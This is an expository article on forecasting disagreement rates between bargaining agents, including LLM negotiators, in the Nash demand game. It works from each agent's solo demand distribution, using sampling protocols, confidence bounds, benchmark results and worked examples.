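# Forecasting bargaining disagreement between two agents from each agent's own demands

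## The demand game and the forecasting problem

In bargaining, parties try to divide something valuable, which economists call the pie, and they gain only if they agree on a division. Disagreement here means that two parties together ask for more than the whole pie. It can happen between people who would both have taken almost any deal over none, and between computer programs that bargain for people. Those programs now include agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) points to emerging marketplaces where such agents act for both the buyer and the seller.

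Before two agents bargain with each other, someone may want to know how often they will fail to agree. The direct method is to let them bargain many times and count the failures. Another method, which takes less work, is to record what each agent demands when it bargains with others and use the two records to estimate how often this pair would disagree. This method needs a precise definition of disagreement, and the usual one comes from the demand game, which is more than seventy years old.

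### The rules

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) sets out the demand game. In its only round, two players simultaneously name the share of a pie they each want. This share is the player's demand, and the other player is their counterpart. If the two demands fit inside the pie, each player gets what they demanded. If the demands add up to more than the pie, both players get a fallback, which is often nothing.

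In symbols, with a pie of 1, demands $x$ and $y$, and fallbacks $d_1$ and $d_2$, the players receive

- $(x, y)$ if $x + y \le 1$,
- $(d_1, d_2)$ if $x + y > 1$.

With a pie of 100 and fallbacks of zero, demands of 60 and 40 produce an agreement, while demands of 60 and 41 leave both players with nothing. Demands of 50 and 30 also produce an agreement, with 20 units left over. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) use a version in which nobody receives the remainder. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, discuss two alternatives, in which the players either halve the remainder or divide the whole pie in proportion to their demands. The same pairs of demands lead to disagreement in all three versions. Players might well choose different demands in each, though, since a player gives up less by demanding modestly when part of the remainder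 comes back.

Real negotiations rarely consist of two sealed numbers. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) treat the game as a model of bargaining in which both sides can bind themselves to a take-it-or-leave-it position, and they share Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often do this. In his lectures *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) applies the game more widely, to two parties who haggle up to a deadline and lose almost nothing by delay. In equilibrium, all that matters about each party is the lowest share it could be brought to accept by the deadline, and those two shares work just like demands. A seller's agent that will talk for an hour but never take less than 60 is in effect demanding 60. If the buyer's agent will never take less than 45, the two can't agree, however long they talk.

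### Why rational players can still clash

Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Demands of 60 and 40, with fallbacks of zero, are an equilibrium. If the first player asks for 59, they get 59 and the spare unit goes to no one. If they ask for 61, the demands total 101 and they get nothing. The second player likewise can't gain by asking for more or less than 40.

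The same argument works for 50–50, 85–15 and every other split that uses up the whole pie, so in whole units there are 101 such equilibria. Positive fallbacks reduce this number, because neither player will accept less than they would get without an agreement. With fallbacks of 30 and 10, the first player's share can be anything from 30 to 90.

Some equilibria also end in disagreement. If both players demand the whole pie of 100 and the fallback is zero, neither can gain by demanding less, since the only demand compatible with the other's 100 is 0. *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game* (Malueg, 2010) studies a more plausible route to disagreement, in which players randomise; the calculations are below. Players can also disagree without being in either kind of equilibrium. Suppose each expects the other to demand 40, and so demands 60. Each demand is the best response to what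 that player expected, but both expectations are wrong, so the demands total 120 and both players get nothing.

Crawford therefore describes bargaining as essentially a coordination problem, in which the outcome depends mainly on the players' beliefs about each other. In three experiments that Crawford reviews, the economist Alvin Roth and collaborators let pairs of people bargain freely over 100 lottery tickets until a deadline. Both sides knew which divisions were possible, yet between 8 and 33 percent of bargains, depending on the conditions, ended in disagreement.

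Nash saw that his game had too many equilibria. In a passage that Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, reprint, he called this a "troublesome non-uniqueness" and proposed to escape it by blurring the edge of the pie. Suppose the players are slightly unsure how large the pie is, so that demands adding up to $s$ turn out to be compatible with probability $p(s)$, which is 1 up to the nominal size of the pie and then drops quickly towards zero. With fallbacks of zero, the first player now expects to get $x \cdot p(x+y)$. At the best choice of $x$ the derivative is zero:

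$$p + x\,p' = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad x = -p/p'.$$

The second player's calculation gives $y = -p/p'$, the same number. The two demands must therefore be equal, and they approach 50–50 as the blur shrinks. Intuitively, asking for one more unit puts a player's whole share at risk, and the player with the larger share has more to lose.

This is elegant but weak as a prediction. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but could not see its relevance. Duman and Trockel (2020), who quote them in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, go further by showing that the equal split comes from treating the players alike. They let the blur affect the two players unequally, by raising $p$ to the power $1/2\alpha$ in the first player's payoff and $1/2(1-\alpha)$ in the second's. The same calculation then gives demands in the ratio $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, so setting $\alpha$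 to 0.7 singles out 70–30 just as firmly as Nash's version singles out 50–50.

Randomised demands make it even harder to derive a disagreement rate from theory alone. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, mentions equilibria in which both players mix between demands of 30 and 70. Under Nash's rules with zero fallbacks, a demand of 30 always earns 30, while a demand of 70 earns 70 if the counterpart asks for 30 and nothing otherwise. A player is willing to mix only if the two demands have the same expected payoff, so the counterpart must ask for 30 with probability 30/70, or 3/7. Each player therefore asks for 70 with probability 4/7, and the two disagree with probability $(4/7)^2$, about 33 percent.

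The same steps work for any low demand $a$ below one half, paired with a high demand of $1-a$, and the disagreement rate comes out as

$$\left(\frac{1-2a}{1-a}\right)^2.$$

Players who mix between demands of 45 and 55 disagree about 3 percent of the time, while those who mix between 10 and 90 disagree 79 percent of the time. Connell and Rasmusen also solve the case in which players may spread their demands over the whole range from 30 to 70, and their solution implies a disagreement rate of about 25 percent. All of these are equilibria between perfectly rational players who know the rules, so the disagreement rate could be anything from zero to nearly 100 percent even if we assume rationality. Narrowing that range requires measuring how the particular players behave.

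### Self-play, cross-play and the forecast

Consider three agents with very simple habits. Agent A always demands 60, agent B always demands 50 and agent C always demands 40. Self-play is a game between two copies of the same agent; cross-play is a game between two different agents. These are all the possible pairings:

| Pairing | Kind | Total demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | self-play | 120 | disagreement |
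| B and B | self-play | 100 | agreement |
| C and C | self-play | 80 | agreement, 20 unclaimed |
| A and B | cross-play | 110 | disagreement |
| A and C | cross-play | 100 | agreement |
| B and C | cross-play | 90 | agreement, 10 unclaimed |

Self-play predicts cross-play poorly. A always makes a deal with C, and B never makes one with A. A developer who tested each agent only against its own copy would wrongly conclude that A cannot make a deal and that B always can.

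The three demands, by contrast, are enough to fill in the whole table. The forecasting problem is likewise to measure each agent once and then predict the outcome for every pair. Real agents, unlike A, B and C, ask for different shares on different occasions, so the measurement has to record how often an agent makes each demand, and the forecast needs a rule for combining two agents' records. The simplest rule, the independence forecast, treats the two agents' demands as unrelated draws. An agent may also ask for more or less depending on whom it faces, so its record against one set of counterparts may not accurately predict its demands against another.

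### Counting pairs

Those complications are worth accepting because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Among $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ different pairs, plus $n$ self-pairings. With 16 agents, there are 120 pairs and 16 self-pairings, or 136 in all. A seventeenth agent adds 17 more, one with each existing agent and one with itself, but a forecaster who works from solo records needs only one new record.

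Suppose a tester wants 100 observations of each agent or each pairing. Recording 16 agents separately takes 1,600 demands. Playing all 136 pairings, including each agent against itself, takes 13,600 games with two demands each, or 17 times as many demands.

Affonso's experiment shows how quickly this becomes a constraint. In its tournament, each of 16 language models played itself and every other model in the group in 38 games, including the Nash demand game, with five trials per combination. Nine other models, from the developers' stronger ranges, played only against scripted opponents, such as a program that copies its counterpart's last move. Counting self-pairings, the 25 models form 325 pairings, of which the tournament covers 136. The other 189 each involve at least one of the nine models.

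An agent here is a model together with its instructions, so even 25 is a low count. Sixteen models with three sets of instructions each make 48 agents, which form 1,128 different pairs, and new releases add more. Affonso found that the rate of cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the other, fell from 50.3 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in the later GPT-5 Nano. Although this result concerns cooperation rather than demands, it is a good reason not to assume that a record made with one version holds for the next. Repeating 16 solo measurements after a round of updates takes far less work than repeating 136 pairings.

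This saving depends on one record per agent being good enough for every counterpart. If each agent needed a new record for each counterpart, forecasting would require at least as many measurements as there are pairings, and would save nothing over letting the pairs play.

### What a disagreement rate is good for

The forecast is mainly useful before two agents meet. A company choosing one of five models to bargain with its suppliers' agents could rank them by how often each would probably fail to close a deal. A marketplace operator could pick out pairs that look likely to deadlock. Researchers who can run only 20 of 120 pairs could use the forecast to decide which 20.

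The tally of failures is much less useful for assigning blame. Suppose the pie is 100 and the fallbacks are 60 for one side and 10 for the other. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, one bargainer likewise had a fallback worth more than half the pie about a quarter of the time. Agreement here creates 30 units beyond the fallbacks, and sharing that gain equally would leave the stronger side with 75 and the weaker with 25. Now suppose the stronger side demands 75, which would give it an equal share of the gain, and the weaker side demands 50, an equal share of the pie. The demands total 125, so the two disagree. People defend both principles, and the tally rises by one whichever side was right. Binmore and colleagues likewise exclude the question of what agreement would be just from their theory of bargaining.

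The disagreement rate also doesn't show whether a deal was worth making. If the fallbacks were instead 60 and 50, they would add up to more than the pie, and every possible division would leave at least one side worse off than walking away. Disagreement would then be the better result, and a pair of agents that always agreed would lose money for at least one side. Two agents that each demand 10 out of 100 never disagree, but they leave 80 units unclaimed every time. A buyer who chose agents by their disagreement rate alone would therefore favour the ones that asked for least.

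## Estimating one agent's distribution of demands

An agent's solo demand distribution records how often it makes each possible demand, pooled over a stated panel of counterparts and situations. It can be written as a cumulative curve, where $F(x)$ is the fraction of demands at or below a share $x$ of the total. An agent that demands 50 out of 100 in four games out of five, and 60 in the fifth, has $F(0.5) = 0.8$ and $F(0.6) = 1$. A tester estimates the curve by having the agent play many games and recording its demands, but several choices in how the games are run affect those demands.

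### The sampling protocol

The measurement has five steps:

1. Fix the size of the pie, the fallbacks and what happens when the demands overshoot.
2. Choose the panel of counterparts and decide what to tell the agent about them.
3. Write the instructions in several wordings, and put the agent in every role it may have to play, such as buyer and seller.
4. Draw repeated samples for each combination.
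5. Convert each demand into a share of the pie, and store it with the counterpart, wording and role that produced it.

An agent's demands may depend on the game's exact rules. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a prize of 20, and when the two demands add up to more than that, a player who demanded less than the other still receives 80 percent of their demand. The best reply to a counterpart who demands all 20 is therefore 19, which earns 15.2 but would earn nothing under Nash's rules. A tester therefore can't pool demands from this game with demands from the 100-token version that Affonso uses, which keeps Nash's rules.

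In a single sealed round, the counterpart can influence the agent's demand only through what the tester tells the agent. The same prompts describe the opponent in several ways, from naive to strategically sophisticated, and each description in effect acts as a different counterpart in the panel. A tester who gives no description gets one distribution, however many counterparts take part. Over repeated rounds, the counterpart's past demands can also influence the agent. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models a counterpart whose next demand depends on the last round. If it demanded half or less and the two demands were compatible, it demands more next time; if they were incompatible, it stays close to its previous demand. An agent's fifth demand against such a program is a different kind of observation from its first, because it can depend on the four earlier rounds.

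The counterparts can be scripts or live agents. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, built a benchmark on interactions between agents, using cases from a business-school negotiation course. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, object that when the counterpart is another language model, either side could be at fault for a bad result. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, models haggle over a price with a counterpart that follows fixed probabilistic rules. A script also stays the same when developers update their models, so records from different months remain comparable. The drawback is that deployed agents bargain with other counterparts, and if those hold out longer than the script, an agent may make different demands of them.

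An agent's role can matter a good deal, so it is safer to keep one curve per role. Of the 13 models Zhang and colleagues tested, 12 took a larger share of the pie in their deals as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 3.7 points, but for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 it was 13.6. A record that pools both roles would be misleading for an agent that only buys.

The content of the instructions can matter even more. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house with copies of themselves. The buyer could pay at most \$235,000 and the seller could accept no less than \$225,000, so the pie was \$10,000. In a scenario with a strong seller, GPT-4.1-mini's median deal was \$232,500 when the instructions included details of the house and comparable properties, and \$225,000 when they left these out, a difference of three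 quarters of the pie. Although these are deals between two copies and not solo demands, they suggest that one wording is not enough to estimate an agent's distribution of demands.

A forecast should use demands sampled at the temperature at which the agent will run. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word; at 0 the model takes the most likely word every time. Suppose an agent at its normal temperature demands 50 in 60 percent of games and 70 in the rest. Against a counterpart that always demands 50, it will fail to agree in 40 percent of games. At temperature 0 it would probably demand 50 in every game and never fail to agree. A hundred runs of one prompt at temperature 0 are also closer to one observation than to a hundred. Zhang and colleagues run each situation once at temperature 0, which shows how a model's offers change across situations but not how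 much they vary when the same situation is repeated.

The last step needs a rule for replies with no readable demand. When the software around TERMS-Bench can't interpret a reply, it accepts the standing offer if that is at least as good as walking away, and otherwise proposes the model's own limit price. It logs these cases as violations. A tester should keep them out of the demand record, since the software produced those numbers, not the model.

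### Soft and hard panels

Suppose a tester plays one agent 100 times against each of two panels and lets it see each counterpart's past demands. Counterparts in the soft panel usually ask for 30 or 40, and those in the hard panel for 60 or 70. The agent asks for more when it expects the other side to give way:

| Agent's demand | Soft panel | Hard panel | Equal weights | 20% soft, 80% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
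| 40 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| 60 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| 70 | 30% | 0% | 15% | 6% |
| Above 50 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 24% |

If a new counterpart always demands 50, the two are forecast to disagree 80, 10, 45 or 24 percent of the time, depending on the column. The agent's habits are the same in every column.

In symbols, if $F_j$ is the agent's curve against counterpart $j$, the solo curve is

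$$F(x) = \sum_j w_j F_j(x),$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The weights should match how often the agent will meet each kind of counterpart. A tester who simply throws all the games together is still choosing weights, only by accident. With 300 games against the soft panel and 100 against the hard one, the pooled record would put 62.5 percent of demands above 50. If nobody knows what mixture the agent will face, the honest course is to report the soft and hard curves separately and accept that the forecast is a range.

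### Why an average is not enough

An agent's average demand can be a poor basis for forecasting disagreement. Suppose an agent demands 50 in nine games out of ten and 90 in the tenth. Its average demand is 54, which suggests that it would always clash with a counterpart demanding 50. It would actually clash in only one game out of ten, when it demands 90. Because 90 is incompatible with any demand above 10, that rare demand also causes all of the agent's disagreements with counterparts that demand 20, 30 or 40.

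The estimate should also preserve spikes in the distribution. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a focal point as the equilibrium that scores highest on some measure of salience, and notes that players are sure to have a unique one only under strong assumptions, such as that they all use the same measure. The equal split is the obvious candidate in the demand game, so a large share of demands may fall on exactly 50. If so, a counterpart that demands 51 instead of 50 turns a large share of its agreements into clashes. Rounding demands to the nearest five would erase that difference, so the record should keep every demand exactly as the agent made it.

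### How many demands to record

With a finite number of games, the recorded curve $\hat F_n$ will differ somewhat from the true curve $F$. A standard result limits how far apart they are likely to be. If the $n$ demands are independent draws from the same distribution, then

$$P\left(\sup_x \left|\hat F_n(x) - F(x)\right| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The expression inside the brackets is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990 (Reeve, 2024, *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*). The bound holds for any distribution, including one with a spike at 50.

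To turn this into a confidence band, set the right-hand side equal to the risk of error $\delta$ that the tester will tolerate. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the half-width of the band, in the form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95 percent confidence $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69. An accuracy of 5 points then requires

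$$n = \frac{3.69}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738.$$

A sample of 100 demands gives a band of plus or minus 13.6 points, which is too wide for many purposes. Narrowing the band to plus or minus 2 points requires 4,612 demands.

The band covers the whole curve at once, so the forecaster can look up any threshold afterwards without weakening the guarantee. For a single threshold chosen in advance, about 385 demands would be enough for 5-point accuracy. The band is least helpful for rare high demands. If 3 percent of the recorded demands are above 80, a 5-point band allows a true figure anywhere from zero to 8 percent. In Reeve's version of the bound, the band's width varies along the curve, and with 738 demands it narrows to roughly 2 points for these high demands.

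The formula assumes that demands are independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the tester writes 20 wordings and samples each 37 times, for 740 demands. If demands from the same wording have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction for clustered samples divides 740 by $1 + 36 \times 0.2 = 8.2$, so the sample is worth about 90 independent demands. Adding wordings would help much more than repeating each one more often. A tester who wants 5-point accuracy against each of six kinds of counterpart, rather than only overall, also needs six times as many demands as the formula gives, or 4,428.

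The same mathematics can show whether two panels really produced different behaviour. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) cites a bound for two equal samples of $n$ demands. Under this bound, if the true curves were the same, a gap of more than 19 points between the recorded curves would be surprising at $n = 100$. The paper also derives limits on the error in the measured gap when the true curves differ. In the example above, the soft and hard curves are 70 points apart at a demand of 50. With 100 demands from each panel, the error is at most about 23 points with 95 percent confidence, so the true curves would be at least 47 points apart at some demand.

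### Negotiations in several turns

Many negotiating agents never state a single demand. They open high, make concessions and eventually accept something or walk away. To put prices on the same scale as demands, let $r_s$ be the lowest price the seller is supposed to accept and $r_b$ the highest the buyer is supposed to pay. The pie is then $r_b - r_s$, and a seller who asks for price $p$ demands the share

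$$x = \frac{p - r_s}{r_b - r_s}.$$

The buyer's demand at the same price is $1 - x$.

Zhang and colleagues print parts of a negotiation in which Claude Opus 4.6 is the seller. Its limit is 49.6 and the scripted buyer's is 82.6, so the pie is 33. Claude opens at 88, moves to 83 and later to 79, which the buyer accepts. As shares of the pie, these demands are 116, 101 and 89 percent. The first two exceed the whole pie, which is possible because Claude doesn't know the buyer's limit.

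The opening demand is the easiest to record, and when the agent moves first, it can't be a reaction to anything the counterpart has done. But it is unusable here as a substitute for a demand in Nash's game, because Claude's opening demand of 116 percent would lead to disagreement even with a buyer who demanded nothing.

An agent's last standing demand, the final offer it made before the negotiation ended, allows for its concessions. It still produces too many predicted disagreements, because a deal closes when one side takes the other's offer, and up to that moment the two standing demands normally add up to more than the pie. In another of the printed negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sells with a limit of 17.8 to a buyer whose limit is 29.7. It comes down from 55 to 34.9, still 144 percent of the pie, and then accepts the buyer's price of 29.72. The buyer was by then asking for nothing, so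 the standing demands totalled 144 percent of the pie, and the two still made a deal. (The paper puts the seller's share of this deal at about zero. That looks like a slip, since a seller who gets the buyer's maximum takes the whole pie.)

The least an agent would accept acts as its demand in Nash's game, as in Crawford's reading of bargaining up to a deadline. This is the hardest of the three to observe. If an agent settles for a share $s$, the deal shows only that its limit was at most $s$. Claude might have accepted far less than 89 percent if the buyer had held out. The people whose negotiations Shah and colleagues use for comparison typically settled at \$230,000, or half the pie each. Treating those shares as limits would imply that neither side would accept less than 50 percent, but their private valuations left both free to accept almost nothing.

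Refusals are little better as evidence of an agent's limit while the bargaining continues. When Claude asked for 79, it described the two sides as less than a dollar apart, so it had just refused more than 86 percent of the pie, presumably hoping for a little more. Only a refusal that ends the negotiation gives a lower bound on the agent's limit. A tester can't rely on the limit in the agent's instructions either, because the agent may not act on them. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker OpenAI model, walked away from almost half of the negotiations in which a deal was possible, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus breached its assigned limit in about 2 percent of episodes.

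A more direct method is to end some negotiations with a take-it-or-leave-it offer whose size the tester picks at random. If the agent accepts any share at or above its limit, the fraction of offers of size $s$ that it accepts estimates $F(s)$, the probability that its limit is $s$ or less. Each answer is only a yes or a no, so this method takes more games than recording demands. Estimating $F(s)$ to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 games for each offer size.

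### A working example: TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench carries out much of this protocol on a large scale. The agent and a scripted counterpart take turns making offers on the price of one item. The counterpart has a hidden limit price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A language model writes the counterpart's messages but does not affect its prices or decisions.

The scripts come in six behaviour families, and the agent never learns which one it faces:

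| Family | What drives its prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | mainly its own hidden state | its stance |
| Taciturn | mainly its own hidden state | nothing useful |
| Expressive | strongly, the agent's recent offers | its stance |
| Strategic | strongly, the agent's recent offers | nothing useful |
| Stochastic | a moderate reaction, with much noise | weak, noisy hints |
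| Adversarial | hard bargaining, with an aggressive stance 80% of the time | mostly pressure |

Zhang and colleagues combine each of these six families with three situations: an ordinary negotiation in which a deal is possible, one in which the counterpart is in more of a hurry, and one in which the two limits rule out any deal. Each combination has 100 episodes, split equally between buying and selling and between moving first and second. Every agent plays the same $6 \times 3 \times 100 = 1{,}800$ episodes.

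In the 1,200 episodes where a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one 95.1 to 99.9 percent of the time, while GPT-4o-mini did so 52.2 percent of the time. The 12 models differed much more in their average share of the pie. Counting failures as zero, Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.4 percent, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro took 52.2 percent despite having the highest deal rate.

Those deal rates don't predict how often two such models would agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simple program that, with each offer, moved only 1 percent of the remaining distance to its limit. It closed 92.2 percent of the possible deals, nearly always by accepting the script's price. Its own offers barely moved, so a forecast based on them would have been badly wrong. Its success depended on the script making concessions, which wouldn't happen between two agents that each wait for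 the other to move.

The families also show how much the panel can matter. In ordinary negotiations, GPT-5.4 took 45.5 percent of the pie from Adversarial scripts and 59.6 percent from Stochastic ones. Zhang and colleagues still find that models have stable bargaining styles, because the share a model took in its deals varied less than half as much across families as between models. That comparison depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which is far below the rest. Without it, the published averages give a standard deviation of about 5.8 points between models and 4.7 points across families for a typical model, so the choice of panel matters almost as much as the choice of model among the 12 stronger models. These figures describe shares, not demands, and a tough script can reduce an agent's share without changing what the agent asks for.

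A forecaster could extract a proper demand record from the logs, starting with the opening offers. Each model moves first in 600 of the episodes where a deal is possible, but only about 300 of those openings are separate observations. The ordinary and hurried negotiations reuse the same prices, and the agent can't see the counterpart's urgency before it opens, so at temperature 0 it should make the same opening offer in both. This gives a band of nearly 8 points, compared with about 5.5 for 600 separate observations. The forecaster would also need the raw prices, because the benchmark's measure of how aggressively an agent opens reaches its maximum at half the pie, so demands of 50 and 116 get the same score.

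## Combining two distributions into a disagreement rate

Once a tester has a demand record for each of two agents, the independence forecast takes only arithmetic. Suppose that A and B now vary their demands, unlike the fixed agents in the first table, and that they bargain over a pie of 100. Their solo records are:

| Demand | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 60% | 20% | never |
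| Agent B | 30% | 50% | never | 20% |

### The formula

If A demands 60, B has to ask for 40 or less for the two to agree. B asks for more than that in 70 percent of games, so a demand of 60 from A has a 70 percent chance of ending in disagreement. A's demands of 40 and 50 clash only with B's 70, which gives each of them a 20 percent chance. Weighting the three chances by how often A makes each demand gives

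$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.30.$$

The forecast is that A and B will disagree in 30 percent of their games. In general, with a pie of 1, let $f_A(x)$ be the fraction of games in which A demands $x$, and let $F_B$ be B's cumulative curve. Then

$$P(D_A + D_B > 1) = \sum_x f_A(x)\,\bigl[1 - F_B(1 - x)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the chance that B demands more than A's demand leaves over. If demands can take any value on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. Starting from B's demands gives the same answer. B's 40 never clashes with A's demands, its 50 clashes only with A's 60, and its 70 clashes with all of them, so the rate is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.30$. For self-play, both distributions come from the same agent's record, and the forecast disagreement rate is 28 percent for A and 36 percent for B.

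Multiplying the two records cell by cell shows where the 30 percent comes from:

| | B demands 40 | B demands 50 | B demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 6%, agreement | 10%, agreement | 4%, disagreement |
| A demands 50 | 18%, agreement | 30%, exact split | 12%, disagreement |
| A demands 60 | 6%, exact split | 10%, disagreement | 4%, disagreement |

The table also gives each agent's expected payoff. If both fallbacks are zero, A can expect 34 units per game and B 32. Of the remaining 34 units, 30 are lost to disagreement and 4 go unclaimed.

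Exact splits make up 36 percent of the games and count as agreements, so a program that tested for "at least 100" instead of "more than 100" would wrongly forecast 66 percent disagreement. Rounding can cause the same mistake on a smaller scale. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $1 - 0.9$ comes out slightly below 0.1, so a program that stores demands as fractions may count 90 and 10 as a disagreement. Storing demands as whole units avoids this.

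Engineers know the calculation as stress–strength reliability. A part fails when the load on it exceeds its strength, and the problem is to find the chance of that when both vary. *A Generalized Notion of Completeness and Its Application* (2025) credits the model to Birnbaum and notes its use in clinical trials as well as engineering. In bargaining, A's demand is the load and whatever B leaves on the table is the strength. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) gives the reliability of two independent quantities as

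$$R = \int_0^1 f_{\text{strength}}(z)\,F_{\text{load}}(z)\,dz.$$

B's demand leaves A 60, 50 or 30 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and A's demand fits within those amounts with probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying each pair of probabilities and adding the products gives a 0.70 chance of agreement.

Reliability engineers often fit a smooth curve to each quantity and work from those curves. For some families of curves, the integral has a simple solution. If the strength has the cumulative curve $z^{a}$ and the load $z^{b}$, the reliability is $a/(a+b)$. This shortcut can distort a bargaining forecast. Replacing the records of A and B with normal curves that have the same averages and spreads raises the forecast from 30 percent to about 53 percent. The normal curves spread the spikes at 50 over neighbouring values, which turns a large share of the exact splits into narrow disagreements.

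### What the formula takes for granted

When A meets B, the chance that A demands $x$ and B demands $y$ is

$$P(D_A = x \mid \text{A faces B}) \times P(D_B = y \mid \text{B faces A},\ D_A = x).$$

The forecast replaces this with $f_A(x)\,f_B(y)$, which takes two assumptions.

One assumption is that each agent's solo record holds against this counterpart. A demanded 60 in 20 percent of its games against the panel, and we assume that it will do the same against B. Suppose instead that A knows B's reputation as a hard bargainer and always demands 40. The two would then disagree only when B demands 70, which happens in 20 percent of games. If B's reputation provoked A into always demanding 60, they would disagree in 70 percent. A rigid agent meets this assumption by definition. A responsive agent meets it if it knows nothing about its counterpart in either the test or the real setting, or if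 it happened to make the same demands against the panel as it does against B.

The other assumption is that the two draws are independent, so that knowing A's demand in a game would not help anyone guess B's. This can be false even when both records are exactly right. Suppose both agents ask for more when the goods are scarce, and that A's demands of 60 all fall in games where B demands 70. Each agent still makes every demand as often as its record shows, but the disagreement rate falls from 30 percent to 20 percent, because a game with two high demands counts as only one disagreement. If the high demands tended to fall in different games, the rate would be above 30 percent.

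If two agents know nothing about each other and submit sealed demands in a single round, the first assumption holds almost by construction. This setup gives less support to the second assumption, because both agents may still be reading the same description of the same goods.

### What averages leave out

Average demands are misleading for pairs, just as they are for single agents. A averages 50 and B averages 51, a total of 101, yet the forecast disagreement rate is 30 percent. An agent that always demands 50 never disagrees with a copy of itself, but A, which also averages 50, disagrees with its copy in 28 percent of games.

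Two agents with low average demands can still disagree often. Suppose each demands 35 on average, so that their demands total 70 on average. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average $m$ exceeds a level $t$ at most a fraction $m/t$ of the time. The total could therefore exceed 100 in up to 70 percent of games. If it did so more often, those games alone would lift the average above 70.

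Getting close to 70 percent requires demands that are linked from game to game. For independent demands the ceiling is lower. Łuczak, Mieczkowska and Šileikis (2016), in *On maximal tail probability of sums*, give the solution that Hoeffding and Shrikhande found in 1955: for two independent draws from one distribution with average $x$ below 0.4, the total reaches 1 with probability at most

$$2x - x^2.$$

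At $x = 0.35$ this is 57.75 percent. *Sharp Tail Bounds Beyond Twice the Mean* (2026) credits the same pair with settling the case of two different distributions, and the ceiling for two agents that both average 35 is still 57.75 percent. In the worst case, each agent demands nearly everything in about 35 percent of games and next to nothing in the rest. They agree only when both demand little, which happens with probability $0.65^2$, or about 42 percent.

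For averages between 40 and 50, the worst-case disagreement rate for two agents with the same distribution becomes $4x^2$, which is 81 percent at an average of 45. An agent comes close to this rate against a copy of itself by demanding slightly more than half the pie in almost nine games out of ten, though no single demand would look unreasonable.

Raising a fixed demand from 50 to 51 against a counterpart that always demands 50 takes the disagreement rate from zero to 100 percent. The jump is smaller when both agents vary their demands, but it can still be large. If A's usual demand were 51 instead of 50, A's average demand would rise by 0.6 and the forecast disagreement rate with B would double from 30 to 60 percent. If A's usual demand were 49, the forecast would stay at 30 percent, because it would still clash only with B's 70.

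A's average demand is enough to give the disagreement rate in one case, when B is equally likely to demand any share from 0 to 100. A demand of 60 from A then clashes 60 percent of the time and a demand of 35 clashes 35 percent of the time, so the disagreement rate equals A's average demand. Few real bargainers are likely to spread their demands so evenly, since demands tend to cluster around an equal split.

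### Recombining recorded demands

A tester has samples of demands, not the true chances. Suppose A and B play five games:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's demand | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| B's demand | 70 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

Two of the five games end in disagreement, or 40 percent. If A's demands in games 3 and 5 had been swapped, A's 60 would have been paired with B's 40 and A's 50 with B's 50, and only one game would have ended in disagreement, or 20 percent. If the demands are independent, the difference between the two rates comes only from which demands happened to be paired.

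Recombination removes that element of chance by comparing every recorded demand of A with every recorded demand of B and counting the clashes. Here there are 25 comparisons. A's 40 clashes with one of B's demands, each of its three 50s clashes with one, and its 60 clashes with four. That makes 8 clashes out of 25, or 32 percent, which is also the average over all the ways the ten demands could have met. In symbols, with $n_A$ recorded demands $a_i$ and $n_B$ recorded demands $b_j$,

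$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } a_i + b_j > 1}{n_A\, n_B}.$$

The forecast formula gives exactly this result when the recorded curves replace the true ones. A and B don't need to have played each other, since both samples can come from games against a panel.

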